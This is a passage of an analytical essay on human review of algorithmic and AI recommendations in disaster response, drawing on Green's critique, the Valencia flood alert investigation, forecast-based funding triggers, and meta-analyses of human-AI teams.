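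In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the investigators did a poor job, but he places more responsibility on the chief and the vendors who gave them such an inaccurate system.

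He also finds a contradiction in how agencies defend these tools. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't a good enough defence. The officials around Colorado Springs made a similar defence when they told residents that evacuation software wouldn't make the final call, though they were presumably using it because they expected it to influence that call.

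Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too strong for disaster work. Much of his evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory prediction tasks, where the reviewer often has little information beyond the case file, while a fire commander may have a crew watching the fire. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight by an unknown amount. His point that human oversight can give false reassurance is stronger, because it applies to any agency that relies on a reviewer without testing whether she catches mistakes. If a county doesn't trust a model to rank zones correctly, Green would tell it to fix the model or stop using it.

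### Fifteen overrides in 200

The number of overrides is poor evidence that a reviewer is doing her job, though agencies sometimes cite overrides as proof. Some of the guidance that Green examined also warns against agreeing with an algorithm too often. In an invented example, software makes 200 yes-or-no recommendations about releasing flood money, and 20 are wrong. The reviewer catches 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides 5% of the right ones. She makes 15 overrides, 9 of them mistaken, and misses 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations.

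| Recommendations | Overrides | Errors without her | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 180 right | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| All 200 | 15 | 20 | 23 |

She has made the results slightly worse. She catches 30% of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly overrides only 5% of the correct ones, but there are nine times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones.

If she catches a share c of the 20 wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides a share w of the 180 right ones, she removes 20c errors and adds 180w. She therefore reduces the total only if c is greater than 9w, which means that more than half of her overrides have to be correct. Only six of the 15 were. With w at 5%, she would have to catch more than 45% of the wrong recommendations.

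The nine is the ratio of right to wrong recommendations, so it rises as the software improves. If only two of the 200 were wrong, she would have to catch errors at 99 times the rate at which she wrongly overrode good advice. At a 5% rate of mistaken overrides, she would introduce more errors than she corrected, even if she caught both.

An auditor who looked only at the log would see 15 overrides in 200 cases, or 7.5%, and might well conclude that she was reviewing actively. A much better reviewer could have the same override rate but get 12 of the 15 overrides right, which would reduce errors from 20 to 11. Telling the original reviewer to override more often could lead to more errors. Doubling both her rates would bring the total to 26, even though an auditor might take her 15% override rate as a sign of more active review.

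Errors in disaster decisions are rarely equally serious, although we have counted them equally so far. In the fund manager's example from earlier, a false alarm wastes $1 million, and a missed flood costs $4 million more than acting would have. With these figures, the result depends on whether people override recommendations to act or recommendations not to act.

If the reviewer only changes "wait" to "release", her six good overrides prevent six missed floods and save $24 million, while her nine bad ones cause nine false alarms and waste $9 million. The fund is $15 million better off, even though she has increased the number of errors. If she only changes "release" to "wait", her six good overrides avoid $6 million of waste, but her nine bad ones cause nine missed floods at a cost of $36 million. The fund is then $30 million worse off. In both cases, the log shows 15 overrides and the results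 show 23 errors.

At these costs, a reviewer who adds releases must be right more than one time in five to save money, and a reviewer who blocks them must be right more than four times in five. The first figure is the cost-loss threshold of 20%. If the software recommends a release whenever a well-calibrated forecast exceeds 20%, the cases in which it recommends waiting all have a lower chance of flooding. A reviewer who overrides some of these at random will be right less than one time in five and will lose money. Even when missed floods are very expensive, she can beat the software only if she has independent information that it lacks.

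For evacuations the imbalance is usually greater, because a missed event can kill people. An official who only adds evacuation orders could be wrong most of the time and still save lives, at least until residents stop believing her. Overrides sometimes lean heavily one way. Green reports that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. He regards these overrides as harmful, but that judgement depends on how bad unnecessary detention is compared with a crime that detention would have prevented. To judge its own reviewer, a county would likewise have to record the direction of each override, find out what happened afterwards, and decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed event.

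### Which decisions should stay with people?

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) advises against relying on AI for moral trade-offs, such as deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one flood. It also advises against relying on AI for decisions that depend on local knowledge, in crises unlike anything in the training data, and for building trust between people. It concludes that AI does well at standardised work with a lot of data, such as monitoring floods and wildfires. Eight experts wrote the review in under six months for SAPEA, a network of European academies that advises the European Commission, at the request of the Commission's emergency coordination centre.

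SAPEA's experts think that values are too abstract for AI to represent adequately. They also question whether AI has any mandate to make moral trade-offs, since it can't take part in the democratic deliberation that settles conflicts between values. Better models could weaken the first objection but wouldn't affect the second, because residents can vote out a mayor who sacrifices one neighbourhood to save another, however good or bad the mayor's reasoning was.

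The rule for ranking evacuation zones, like a funding threshold, is a moral decision that people have to make before the emergency. Ranking zones by the time left, for example, puts speed ahead of the number of residents who can't drive. An official who approves the ranking at 2 a.m. may never notice that anyone made that choice. SAPEA accepts AI for collecting and analysing information and urges caution about the step from analysis to decision, but that step is hard to locate when the analysis already includes a moral decision.

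The advice about unfamiliar crises is also hard to apply, because someone has to recognise that a crisis is unfamiliar. SAPEA notes that current models can be overconfident when conditions differ from their training data. A commander who waits for the software to report low confidence before taking over may therefore wait too long. She needs another warning, such as a crew reporting fire behaviour they have never seen.

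Nobody has yet established how much human control is enough for each of these uses. SAPEA found much research on human control of weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems, but apparently no evidence on suitable levels for crisis management. It also observed that crisis tools don't consistently include human approval, and that developers and agencies don't consistently test that approval under stress. Its experts add that requiring approval preserves a person's authority only as far as that person can understand and question the advice. They recommend leaving moral decisions to people on principle, with support from research in other fields, but no trial has shown that emergency officials make those decisions better.

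The EU's Chief Scientific Advisors welcomed the review and went further in one respect, stressing that the availability of AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making, according to UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*. A single well-informed commander with plenty of time and full power to refuse would meet nearly every condition for a real decision, but residents who had no say in how the county ranks their streets could still object that the decision wasn't inclusive.

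## Why do institutions lean on the model's output?

An official with good information, plenty of time and full power to refuse can still approve a recommendation she doubts because refusing would put her career at greater risk. Her employer may also prefer the model's answer for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. For example, a fixed trigger attracts insurers, and software can cost less than a team of analysts.

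### What a wrong override costs the official

Suppose an official puts the chance that the model is wrong at q. She faces a personal penalty, such as a reprimand or a hostile news story, if she overrides the model and it turns out to be right, or if she agrees with it and it turns out to be wrong. Let the penalty be k for a wrong override and 1 for a wrong agreement. Her expected penalty is then k(1 − q) if she overrides and q if she agrees, so overriding is better for her only when q is greater than k/(k + 1).

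If both mistakes are equally bad for her, k is 1, and her best choice is to override whenever she thinks the model is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a wrong override is ten times as bad for her as a wrong sign-off, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Even if she were 80% sure that the software had chosen the wrong zone, signing would still be safer for her.

Paperwork makes her even less likely to override the model. If every override requires a written report, which adds a burden of h whether or not she was right, the threshold for overriding rises to (k + h)/(k + 1).

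| Cost of a wrong override, compared with a wrong agreement | Threshold with no report | Threshold if the report costs half as much as a wrong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 20% | 60% |
| The same | 50% | 75% |
| Four times | 80% | 90% |
| Ten times | 91% | 95% |

If the report is as much trouble as a wrong agreement, the threshold reaches 100% in every row and she never gains by overriding.

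In the earlier flood example, the fund does best to release the money whenever the chance of flooding is above 20%. If the model recommended waiting, the fund's manager would start overriding it at 20% only if a needless release harmed her personally a quarter as much as a missed flood. If it harmed her ten times as much as a missed flood, she would hold the money back even at a 50% chance, when waiting costs the fund $2.5 million on average and releasing costs $1 million.

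The ratio of ten is only an illustration. An official may well be blamed more for a wrong override because she made it alone, whereas she can share the blame for a wrong agreement with the agency that bought the model and the company that sold it. But Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" suggests that the person nearest an accident can be blamed even for following the system, which would lower the ratio.

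### The late alert in Valencia

A criminal investigation in Spain gives some evidence of what officials get into trouble for. Floods killed 234 people in Valencia province on 29 October 2024, according to Europa Press' *La Audiencia rechaza la petición de Pradas y Argüeso*. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of the emergency, and Emilio Argüeso, her deputy, are under investigation for reckless homicide and reckless injury. The alert to mobile phones went out at 20:11, after most of the victims had died, according to El País' *El Tribunal Superior valenciano confirma su decisión de no investigar a Mazón* (2026).

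The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has reconstructed the delay. *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?* (Ferrer, 2026) and *La jueza rechaza el recurso de Pradas y mantiene su prueba caligráfica* (El País, 2026) report the times from her rulings.

| Time | What happened, according to the judge |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | The emergency coordination centre convenes |
| 17:20 | The mobile alert system is already under discussion |
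| 17:45 | Jorge Suárez, a senior emergency official, reads out a draft telling people to go to high ground |
| 18:00 | Pradas, who has not adopted the draft, suspends the meeting to think about the options |
| 18:38 | A technician emails a draft telling people to stay at home |
| 19:08 | "Stay at home" becomes "avoid travelling" |
| 20:11 | The alert goes out |

A technician working from home validated and sent the final message in under three minutes, almost two and a half hours after Suárez read out the first draft. Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* (2026) reports that the judge blames the delay on indecision and what she calls "absurd" legal debate about confinement. Pradas doubted whether she could legally tell people to stay at home, although Suárez assured her that she could. José Manuel Cuenca, chief of staff to the regional president, Carlos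 Mazón, had told Pradas that confining the whole province would be outrageous.

The judge considers the message wrong as well as late. It left out advice to go up to the first floor, which Pradas had written in her own notes. Pradas acknowledges the notes, and her lawyers say Suárez took them at about 19:45 to prepare the alerts. They argue this proves the coordination centre had already settled and authorised the wording, according to Levante-EMV's *La exconsellera Pradas acude al juzgado de la dana* (2026).

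In this sequence, emergency staff drafted the warnings and a minister hesitated to accept them, but nobody overrode a model. The investigation concerns a warning that came too late, which suggests that officials have more to fear from a missed event than from a false alarm, at least when many people die. One case can't show how often courts pursue officials over needless alerts, but suppose that a missed event is ten times as bad for an official as a false alarm. If the software recommends evacuating, she has to be more than 91% sure that it is wrong for refusing to be the safer choice. If it recommends waiting, she should order an evacuation once she sees more than a 9% chance that it is wrong. Fear of prosecution would then make her lean towards warning people, and she would defer to the software only when it recommended the same.

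Software could still protect an official who waits. If following its advice cut her personal penalty for a missed event from ten to one, she would need to be more than 50% sure the advice was wrong before she acted on her own judgement. A record of the available information might also matter in court. Pradas asked the judge to request the communications of two other officials, partly to establish what data and warnings they had about the Poyo ravine. In November 2026 an appeal court refused her request for one official's messages. A forecast on file would presumably help a defendant in her position if it showed no danger, and help the prosecution if it showed danger.

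Officials can also face pressure not to warn too widely before they face the threat of prosecution. Cuenca's objection reached Pradas during the emergency, when nobody knew whether there would be a court case.

Formal authority also mattered to the outcome. Mazón is not under investigation for the deaths, because the regional high court found that he had no "position of guarantor". RTVE's *El TSJ valenciano confirma su decisión de no investigar a Mazón* (2026) explains that homicide by reckless omission requires this specific duty to act. Under the region's rules, Pradas was in charge. An official who worries about liability could conclude that it is safer to stay out of the chain of command, or to describe the decision as a technical one. Pradas had maintained that the alert was purely a matter for technicians, but *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) reports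 that the judge thinks video from the coordination centre refutes this, because it shows Pradas giving instructions about the message. Attributing a decision to technicians is harder when they can testify that they proposed something else. A model can't testify, though its logs might show that it recommended something different.

In September 2026 the judge extended the investigation to the end of April 2027, partly because she was waiting for data on Cuenca's lost messages (Plaza, *La jueza de la dana prorroga la investigación hasta abril de 2027*, 2026). In October she found clear indications that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, an outlying district of Valencia, if they had carried out their duties (El Salto, *La jueza de la dana apunta a Pradas y Argüeso*, 2026). By early December she was still giving the parties recordings of calls from the emergency centre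 (Infobae, *La jueza de la dana incorpora más audios del 29O*, 2026). The Supreme Court is considering whether to open proceedings against Mazón for false testimony after a complaint from the Valencian Socialists (Tarazona, *El Tribunal Supremo investiga si abrir diligencias contra Mazón por falso testimonio*, 2026). The case shows what officials risk, but a court has yet to decide whether Pradas and Argüeso committed a crime.

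### Why funders want a fixed trigger

Apart from any fear of blame, institutions have a financial reason to defer to the model, because payouts tied to its forecasts are easier to insure. Suppose a fund pays out $10 million whenever a forecast crosses a threshold. If past forecasts crossed it about once in five years, the average cost is $2 million a year, and an insurer can set a price. If a committee could also release the money on its own judgement, and payouts could come anywhere between once in five years and once in two, the average cost could be anything from $2 million to $5 million a year. The insurer would have to charge for that uncertainty or decline the business.

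Thompson and Gibbins observe that schemes tend to move towards fixed triggers as they grow. Their example is Start Ready, a risk pool that has taken over some of the early action that the Start Fund's committee used to approve case by case. Because Start Ready uses set triggers, it can buy reinsurance (insurance for whoever carries the risk) in case payouts use up the pool. The committee is better at handling events that nobody can model, and has released money ahead of a disease outbreak in Madagascar. Giving up some of that flexibility may be worthwhile if it helps more people, but the network does so to get reinsurance, whether or not the committee was making poor decisions.

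Basis risk, the risk that what a trigger pays for doesn't match what people need, also affects insurers and villagers differently. Missed floods average out across an insurer's contracts, but not for a village that got no money for its only flood. Thompson and Gibbins find that financiers therefore tend to value consistency, while people running operations tend to value adaptability. When the financiers' requirements go into the contract, a manager who wants to make an exception for the village can't.

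The contract can make a payout depend heavily on a single measurement. Mexico had a catastrophe bond, which pays a government from investors' money if a specified disaster occurs. The bond paid nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and a reduced amount after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. In both cases, the payout depended on an estimate of the hurricane's central pressure, which a private storm chaser's readings had significantly influenced. A forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center told reporters that he had avoided looking at the payout terms of such bonds so that he could judge the data without knowing the financial consequences. Human judgement could thus still affect the payout, but the person exercising it had good reason not to consider whether Mexico needed the money.

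Thompson and Gibbins's small survey suggests that organisations don't routinely test the forecast behind a fixed trigger for the decision at hand, which makes the trigger less safe to rely on. They often choose a forecast because it is available and its provider has a good reputation. Several respondents left evaluation to experts or assumed it was the provider's job. But the provider may have tested how well the model predicts average rainfall, which is a poor guide to how well it predicts the rare downpour that floods a village. The fund and the provider can then each believe that the other has checked the forecast.

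### A drought plan without a drought

In June 2020 CERF released $15 million for Somalia under the first of its forecast-based plans. OCHA, which manages the fund, had drafted the plan for drought. In *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia*, Gettliffe (2021) explains that Covid-19, locusts and flooding, rather than drought, had raised the forecast of hunger. She wrote the paper for the Centre for Disaster Protection, which was helping OCHA learn from the pilot, and drew on 24 interviews.

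The trigger used the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a five-phase scale of hunger in which phase 3 is a crisis and phase 4 an emergency. It had two parts, both of which had to be met:

- Analysts projected that more than 20% of the population would be in phase 3 or worse.
- They also projected either a further 5% increase in the population in phase 3, or 2.5% of the population in phase 4 or worse.

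Somalia's food security analysts projected that 22% of people would be in phase 3 or worse from July to September. The formula did not include rainfall, so any combination of shocks could trigger it.

Money had also influenced that design. A partnership with the World Bank could bring much more funding, but OCHA had to negotiate over models and indicators, and the partners ended up using food insecurity as a proxy. Gettliffe reports that the process left some humanitarian partners sceptical and feeling that transparency had been lost.

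The plan didn't say what to do if something other than drought set off the trigger, so people disagreed about whether to release the money. OCHA gave five reasons for going ahead. The projection had met the trigger, and OCHA treated "action as default" because a trigger was meant to reduce uncertainty about when to act. It also wanted to reduce the combined harm from the three shocks, encourage other emergency funds to act early, and learn from the activation.

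There is a good case for the release. More than a fifth of the population was heading for a food crisis, and a hungry household needs help whether locusts or drought ruined its crops. Once it received proposals, CERF also paid out much faster than it previously could, because OCHA had already worked closely with agencies on their activities. If officials had reconsidered the release after the trigger was met, they might have lost some of the time saved, and they would have taught their partners that a trigger releases money only if headquarters still agrees on the day.

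The objections are mostly about what the money could achieve. Agencies had designed their activities to soften a drought, and the timing didn't fit the new threats. They struggled to agree on whom to help and had to do much of the replanning that the framework was meant to avoid. The main constraint seemed to be their capacity to carry out the work rather than funding. They worked from July to December, so some of the help probably came after the period the projection covered. Gettliffe found it unclear how much harm the activities had prevented, if any.

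The release seems defensible on balance, but "action as default" is the weakest reason for it. Partners had agreed to that default for a drought, and their agreement didn't establish whether the same activities made sense for locusts and floods. Need was a much stronger reason. It would also have justified an ordinary discretionary grant from CERF, with activities designed for the actual crisis, though that might have taken longer.

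OCHA also had institutional reasons to activate the plan. Conditions had very nearly met the trigger in 2019, and a pilot that never pays out produces little evidence about early payments. The reasonable wish to learn from a pilot gives the people running it an interest in saying yes. Anyone who objected would have had to argue against both the model and sending $15 million to a country in need.

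### Speed, staffing and vendors

Time pressure gives institutions another reason to drop a review. Suppose a cyclone forecast becomes reliable enough to act on 60 hours before landfall, and aid workers need 54 hours to distribute supplies. That leaves six hours for every meeting and signature. If distribution took 66 hours, it could not finish before landfall even without a review, which Thompson and Gibbins call an anticipation gap. An organisation can close the gap by working faster, accepting a less certain forecast or improving the forecast. Better forecasts take years of research and less certain ones produce more false alarms, so shortening the approval can look like the easiest option, and the harm from doing so appears only when a recommendation is wrong.

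Understaffed institutions can lack people who might disagree with the model. Thompson and Gibbins heard of underfunded weather services with high turnover, and of forecasters who had to choose between issuing a forecast that people needed and testing the model properly. In some places an expert corrects a known bias in a forecast, but the organisation may rely on one person to do this. If she leaves, it may keep using the forecast uncorrected, and her successor may not know about the bias.

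In the US, the Department of Energy uses software from the company Dataminr to gather information about incidents near its sites, including those of the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department wrote in its own inventory that the AI works "in place of a large team", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*. The department first used the tool in January 2025 and expected faster reporting and possible savings. The inventory refers to a team that the department would otherwise have needed, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a job. The software reports incidents and doesn't decide whom to evacuate. But without that team, fewer people may be able to notice an incident that the software misses. The department listed no measures for reducing the tool's risks and did not answer FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

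Vendors gain influence when their customers can't evaluate the product. Many catastrophe models are commercial secrets, so the organisations that rely on them can't inspect them. One of Thompson and Gibbins's interviewees said, "There is no alternative", and explained that another model might give a different answer but nobody would know which was more valid. The same person took some comfort from an insurer's willingness to cover the risk, because it meant somebody else with technical skill had approved the model. The insurer's willingness is reasonable evidence that it expects to make money, but weaker evidence that the right villages will get paid, because an insurer can profit from a contract that often pays the wrong ones. Thompson and Gibbins add that inertia can keep organisations using these models, and recommend contracts that make the outside provider explicitly responsible for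 the trigger.

An institution can keep trusting its software long after the evidence suggests it is wrong. Faulty accounting software and the UK Post Office's trust in it led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat this as automation bias, because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves than that the system was wrong. The software wasn't AI and the case didn't involve disasters, but it is a useful warning about override logs, since an institution that treats its system as infallible will count every disagreement with it as the person's mistake.

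### The Army's default and the Navy's

The US Army and Navy have used similar air-defence systems with opposite instructions. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and both can identify and fire at a threat without human input, while a person watches and can stop the engagement. Kahn and colleagues compare them to show how an organisation's rules and training can affect how much its staff trust a system.

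Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics found that the training relied on rote drills and gave little practice in judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had made operators more inclined to trust it. The friendly-fire deaths described earlier followed in 2003. In some of that year's incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. A researcher quoted in the study concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

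The Navy gave people more of the work of identifying aircraft. Several trained sailors take part, and they can do it manually even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, but it also said they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct response. Sailors could therefore distrust the machine and still act without caution, as the crew of the Vincennes had in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner.

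The comparison is good evidence that an organisation can use similar technology without deferring to it. It is little help in judging which approach is safer, because Kahn and colleagues compare a few disasters and don't give error rates. The two services also faced different threats, and the disasters were 15 years apart.

A county can end up with a default like the Army's without writing it down. It might tell commanders to approve the software's evacuation zones unless they can show an error, or score its drills by how quickly commanders issue the orders. If every recommendation in those drills is correct, a commander who doesn't check them will be the fastest and get the best score.

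## Would a fixed rule do better than a human check?

If commanders approve every zone that the software recommends, their approval takes time and prevents no errors. A county could try to help them catch more mistakes, or it could let the software issue the orders. Some humanitarian funds already do something similar. The Red Cross, for example, releases money based on a forecast, without anyone reassessing the forecast on the day.

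### What discretion costs

An early warning doesn't oblige anyone to fund a response. Nearly 260,000 people died of hunger in Somalia in the famine of 2010 to 2012 despite early warnings, as Lieberman reports in *Early humanitarian action can save lives, money. But it comes with uncertainty* (2021). A trigger agreed beforehand would have committed some money when the warnings came. But it wouldn't have guaranteed that food reached people during a civil war, so it is hard to say how many deaths it could have prevented.

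Waiting can also rule out cheaper kinds of help. An officer at CERF, the UN's emergency fund, told Lieberman that a new borehole in Somalia costs $75,000, while three months of water deliveries by truck cost about $94,000. Each supplies 3,000 people, but the borehole will probably still be there the following year. If a committee waits until the wells are dry, trucks may be the only option left.

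Committees are also prone to biases in how members process information and influence one another. Thompson and Gibbins list these biases among the disadvantages of deciding case by case, along with slower reactions and inconsistent use of information. A committee that released money last month and saw no flood might demand stronger evidence this month. It would then treat two villages with the same forecast differently, whereas a fixed trigger would treat them alike.

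The Start Network's response to Hurricane Irma in 2017 shows how slow discretion can be. Discussion began a week before landfall, but according to Wilkinson and colleagues, uncertainty about where the hurricane would hit delayed action.

A fixed rule would not necessarily have been faster. Suppose a storm will hit one of three islands, each equally likely. A 50% trigger would release nothing until the storm's track became clearer. A 20% trigger, which suits the earlier example of $1 million to act and $5 million in avoidable losses, would release money for all three islands at once. The fund would spend $3 million to avoid $5 million in losses.

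If the fund waits and still has time to act once the track is clear, it spends $1 million on the right island and gains $4 million. If it runs out of time, it gains nothing. Waiting is therefore better on average if the chance of running out of time is less than half.

So the Start Network may have had a good reason to hesitate. But a committee might keep waiting for the next forecast, since a new one comes out every six hours. A rule can limit the wait in advance, for example by releasing money for every threatened island three days before the earliest likely landfall.

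### Do people make the software's answer worse?

The broadest evidence for removing the reviewer comes from experiments on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with an almost entirely new set of studies.

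Both reviews use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). A negative g means the combination did worse.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
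| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

In the 2024 review, people performed better on average with AI than without it, but the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is also how sign-off usually works. For tasks with a fixed set of options, such as evacuating or waiting, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.27.

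The average conceals a large difference between two kinds of case. When the AI was better than people on its own, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's (−0.54). When people were better on their own, the combination beat both (0.46). One experiment found both patterns with the same set-up and different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
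| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. By that reasoning, a fund would do better without a duty officer who knows nothing about rivers, but might do worse without a hydrologist. A county may find it harder to tell which kind of reviewer it has, because its commander could be worse than the model at predicting a grass fire on an open slope but better once embers start landing on roofs.

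Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" is also somewhat unfair to the combination. Researchers know which was better only after the experiment, but an agency has to choose beforehand. The higher of two measured scores is also more likely to have benefited from luck, which makes the combination look a little worse than it is. An average over many tasks also doesn't reflect that one missed evacuation may matter more than a hundred needless ones.

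*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023. That offered some hope that the problem was disappearing. The loss in the 2026 review makes this less likely, but its studies varied widely, and AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked only 30 sampled papers at each stage. They also excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so the result is little evidence about a flood trigger that compares a forecast with a threshold.

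Dividing the task between the person and the software might avoid the loss without removing the person. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that other features of those studies might explain this. The 2024 review had only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to settle the matter. In an evacuation, the software could calculate how long each zone takes to empty, and the commander could use what she knows from the crews to judge whether the fire has crossed the ridge, without second-guessing the traffic calculation.

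### The 38.93% claim

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) seems to make the case for disasters in particular. It reports that its AI system was right 88% of the time and human operators 63.34%. The paper describes the system as 38.93% more accurate, which is the gap of about 25 percentage points as a share of the human score.

Participants judged whether a tweet with a picture was informative about a disaster, what kind of humanitarian matter it concerned, and how severe the damage was. They then judged damage in a satellite image and a drone image. They made no evacuation decisions. The program drew each item at random, so the five items in a "scenario" could come from different disasters.

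The 61 "operators", recruited through Facebook, LinkedIn and close contacts, were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 people whom the researchers call stakeholders in disaster management. Stakeholders scored 65.2% and victims 65.8%. With so few stakeholders the comparison is rough, but it suggests that professional experience made little difference on this task.

Some of the human mistakes may have come from how the researchers defined a correct answer. To simplify the categories, they counted minor damage as "major damage" in the satellite images but as "no damage" in the drone images. A participant who judged minor damage the same way in both would be marked wrong on one. The AI had learned from thousands of examples labelled this way, whereas participants had a short training section on a website.

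The scoring also discouraged caution. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost five, and asking for more data lost one. In the final evaluation, people asked for more data about 10% of the time, and the AI never did. A commander who asks a crew to look again before ordering 5,000 people onto a canyon road may be making the best decision.

The study doesn't test whether a reviewer helps, because participants never saw the AI's output and so couldn't correct it or be misled by it. The results give some support to using AI to sort incoming pictures during a disaster, when staff may have thousands to look at. Dcruz and colleagues write that practical use would require legal and ethical checks and safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions.

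### Choosing the threshold in advance

Defenders of automatic release argue that a fixed trigger moves human authority earlier. Officials can choose the threshold in an ordinary working week, compare it with past floods, and hear objections from people who live by the river. They also choose before they know which district will flood next, whereas a minister who decides during a flood knows whose voters would get the money.

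The argument for a fixed rule is strong when people outside the scheme can understand the rule. Thompson and Gibbins found that designers often prefer simple triggers for this reason. One practitioner accepted higher basis risk in exchange for a simpler scheme. Another complained that the pursuit of accuracy leaves very few people who understand the trigger, so everyone else blames it when something goes wrong.

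A trigger that combines rainfall, soil moisture and planting date may match a drought better than one based on rainfall alone, but far fewer people can debate it in a public meeting. An agency that wants the threshold to be a public decision may therefore have to accept a cruder rule and more mistakes.

People can also agree to a rule without understanding what it leaves out. The practitioner who chose the simpler scheme told Thompson and Gibbins that countries assume their insurance will pay in a major disaster and lose trust when it doesn't. If a finance minister signed the contract with that assumption, his decision was no better informed than a rushed approval on the day of the disaster.

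### When the rule is wrong

A decision made calmly in advance can still be wrong, as it was in Malawi's 2016 drought. African Risk Capacity, which insures African governments, decides whether to pay by combining crop yields estimated from satellite rainfall data with data on vulnerability. Its model at first indicated no payout for Malawi. Thompson and Gibbins connect this failure to inappropriate data about crop planting. African Risk Capacity reportedly paid only after a review.

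An official who confirmed the model's result that day would have seen a payout of zero and perhaps a rainfall map. To find the mistake, she would have needed to know what farmers had planted. An agricultural officer could have told her, or told the model's designers a year earlier. Thompson and Gibbins conclude that schemes need local data and local scrutiny to catch such errors in advance. A review after the drought can correct the payment, but by then families may have sold their animals.

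Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 and paid out after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Such a bond pays when a storm meets the conditions in the contract, however much damage it does, so these outcomes alone don't show that the trigger failed in 2024 and worked in 2025. If Jamaica had knowingly bought cover only for more extreme storms, perhaps because wider cover cost more, the bond worked as intended in both years. If officials had expected it to cover a storm like Beryl, they had chosen the wrong trigger or misunderstood it. Either way, a country with such a bond needs other money for storms that don't meet the conditions.

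A payout that rises gradually would reduce the harm from a near miss. Suppose a bond pays $100 million if a hurricane's central pressure is 930 millibars or lower, and nothing if it is 931 (stronger hurricanes have lower pressure). An error of one millibar can decide whether the bond pays $100 million or nothing. If the payout instead rose by $5 million for each millibar below 950, up to the same maximum, the same error would change the payout by only $5 million. Thompson and Gibbins recommend graded payouts where the benefit justifies the extra complexity. But a graded payout wouldn't have helped Malawi if the model still had the wrong crop data.

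Sometimes neither a rule nor a committee can do much about a bad forecast. In 2020, according to Lieberman, a flood in Nepal hit a town outside the area that scientists had projected would be worst affected. A trigger based on that projection would have sent help to the wrong places, and a committee relying on it would probably have done the same. Either procedure might have worked better if it had included a way to consult people in the town.

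### Why conflict resists fixed triggers

Thompson and Gibbins describe the choice between rules and committees as a trade-off between consistency and adaptability. A fixed trigger uses information the same way each time and can release money quickly. A committee can consider a second disaster, a political crisis or how much money the fund has left. The Start Fund has used this freedom to act on an expected rise in people crossing into Costa Rica, for which no standard forecast exists.

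A scheme can try to combine some of the benefits of a fixed rule and a human check. Thompson and Gibbins suggest graded triggers, so that staff check who is available when a forecast has low confidence, and open shelters or evacuate when it has high confidence. They also suggest letting a scheme withdraw a trigger if the forecast improves, with conditions that stop the trigger from switching on and off. They would keep both ideas for established schemes, because people need to understand a new scheme first.

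For violence and displacement, the case for a committee is stronger. *Rethinking anticipatory action in conflict situations*, an article on the website of Bond, a UK network of aid organisations, argues that conflict lacks the regular patterns and consistent indicators that make a weather trigger possible. Data from a war zone is often sparse, politically sensitive or quickly out of date. The Start Fund's members instead compare local reports, past events and expert opinion. If the crisis doesn't develop, agencies can return unspent money.

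People in a conflict, unlike a river, can also react to the rule. An armed group that knew how many displaced families would trigger funding might drive out more people or hide those already displaced. Weather triggers can be manipulated too. Thompson and Gibbins warn that an insurer or its client could take extra storm measurements and report only the convenient ones.

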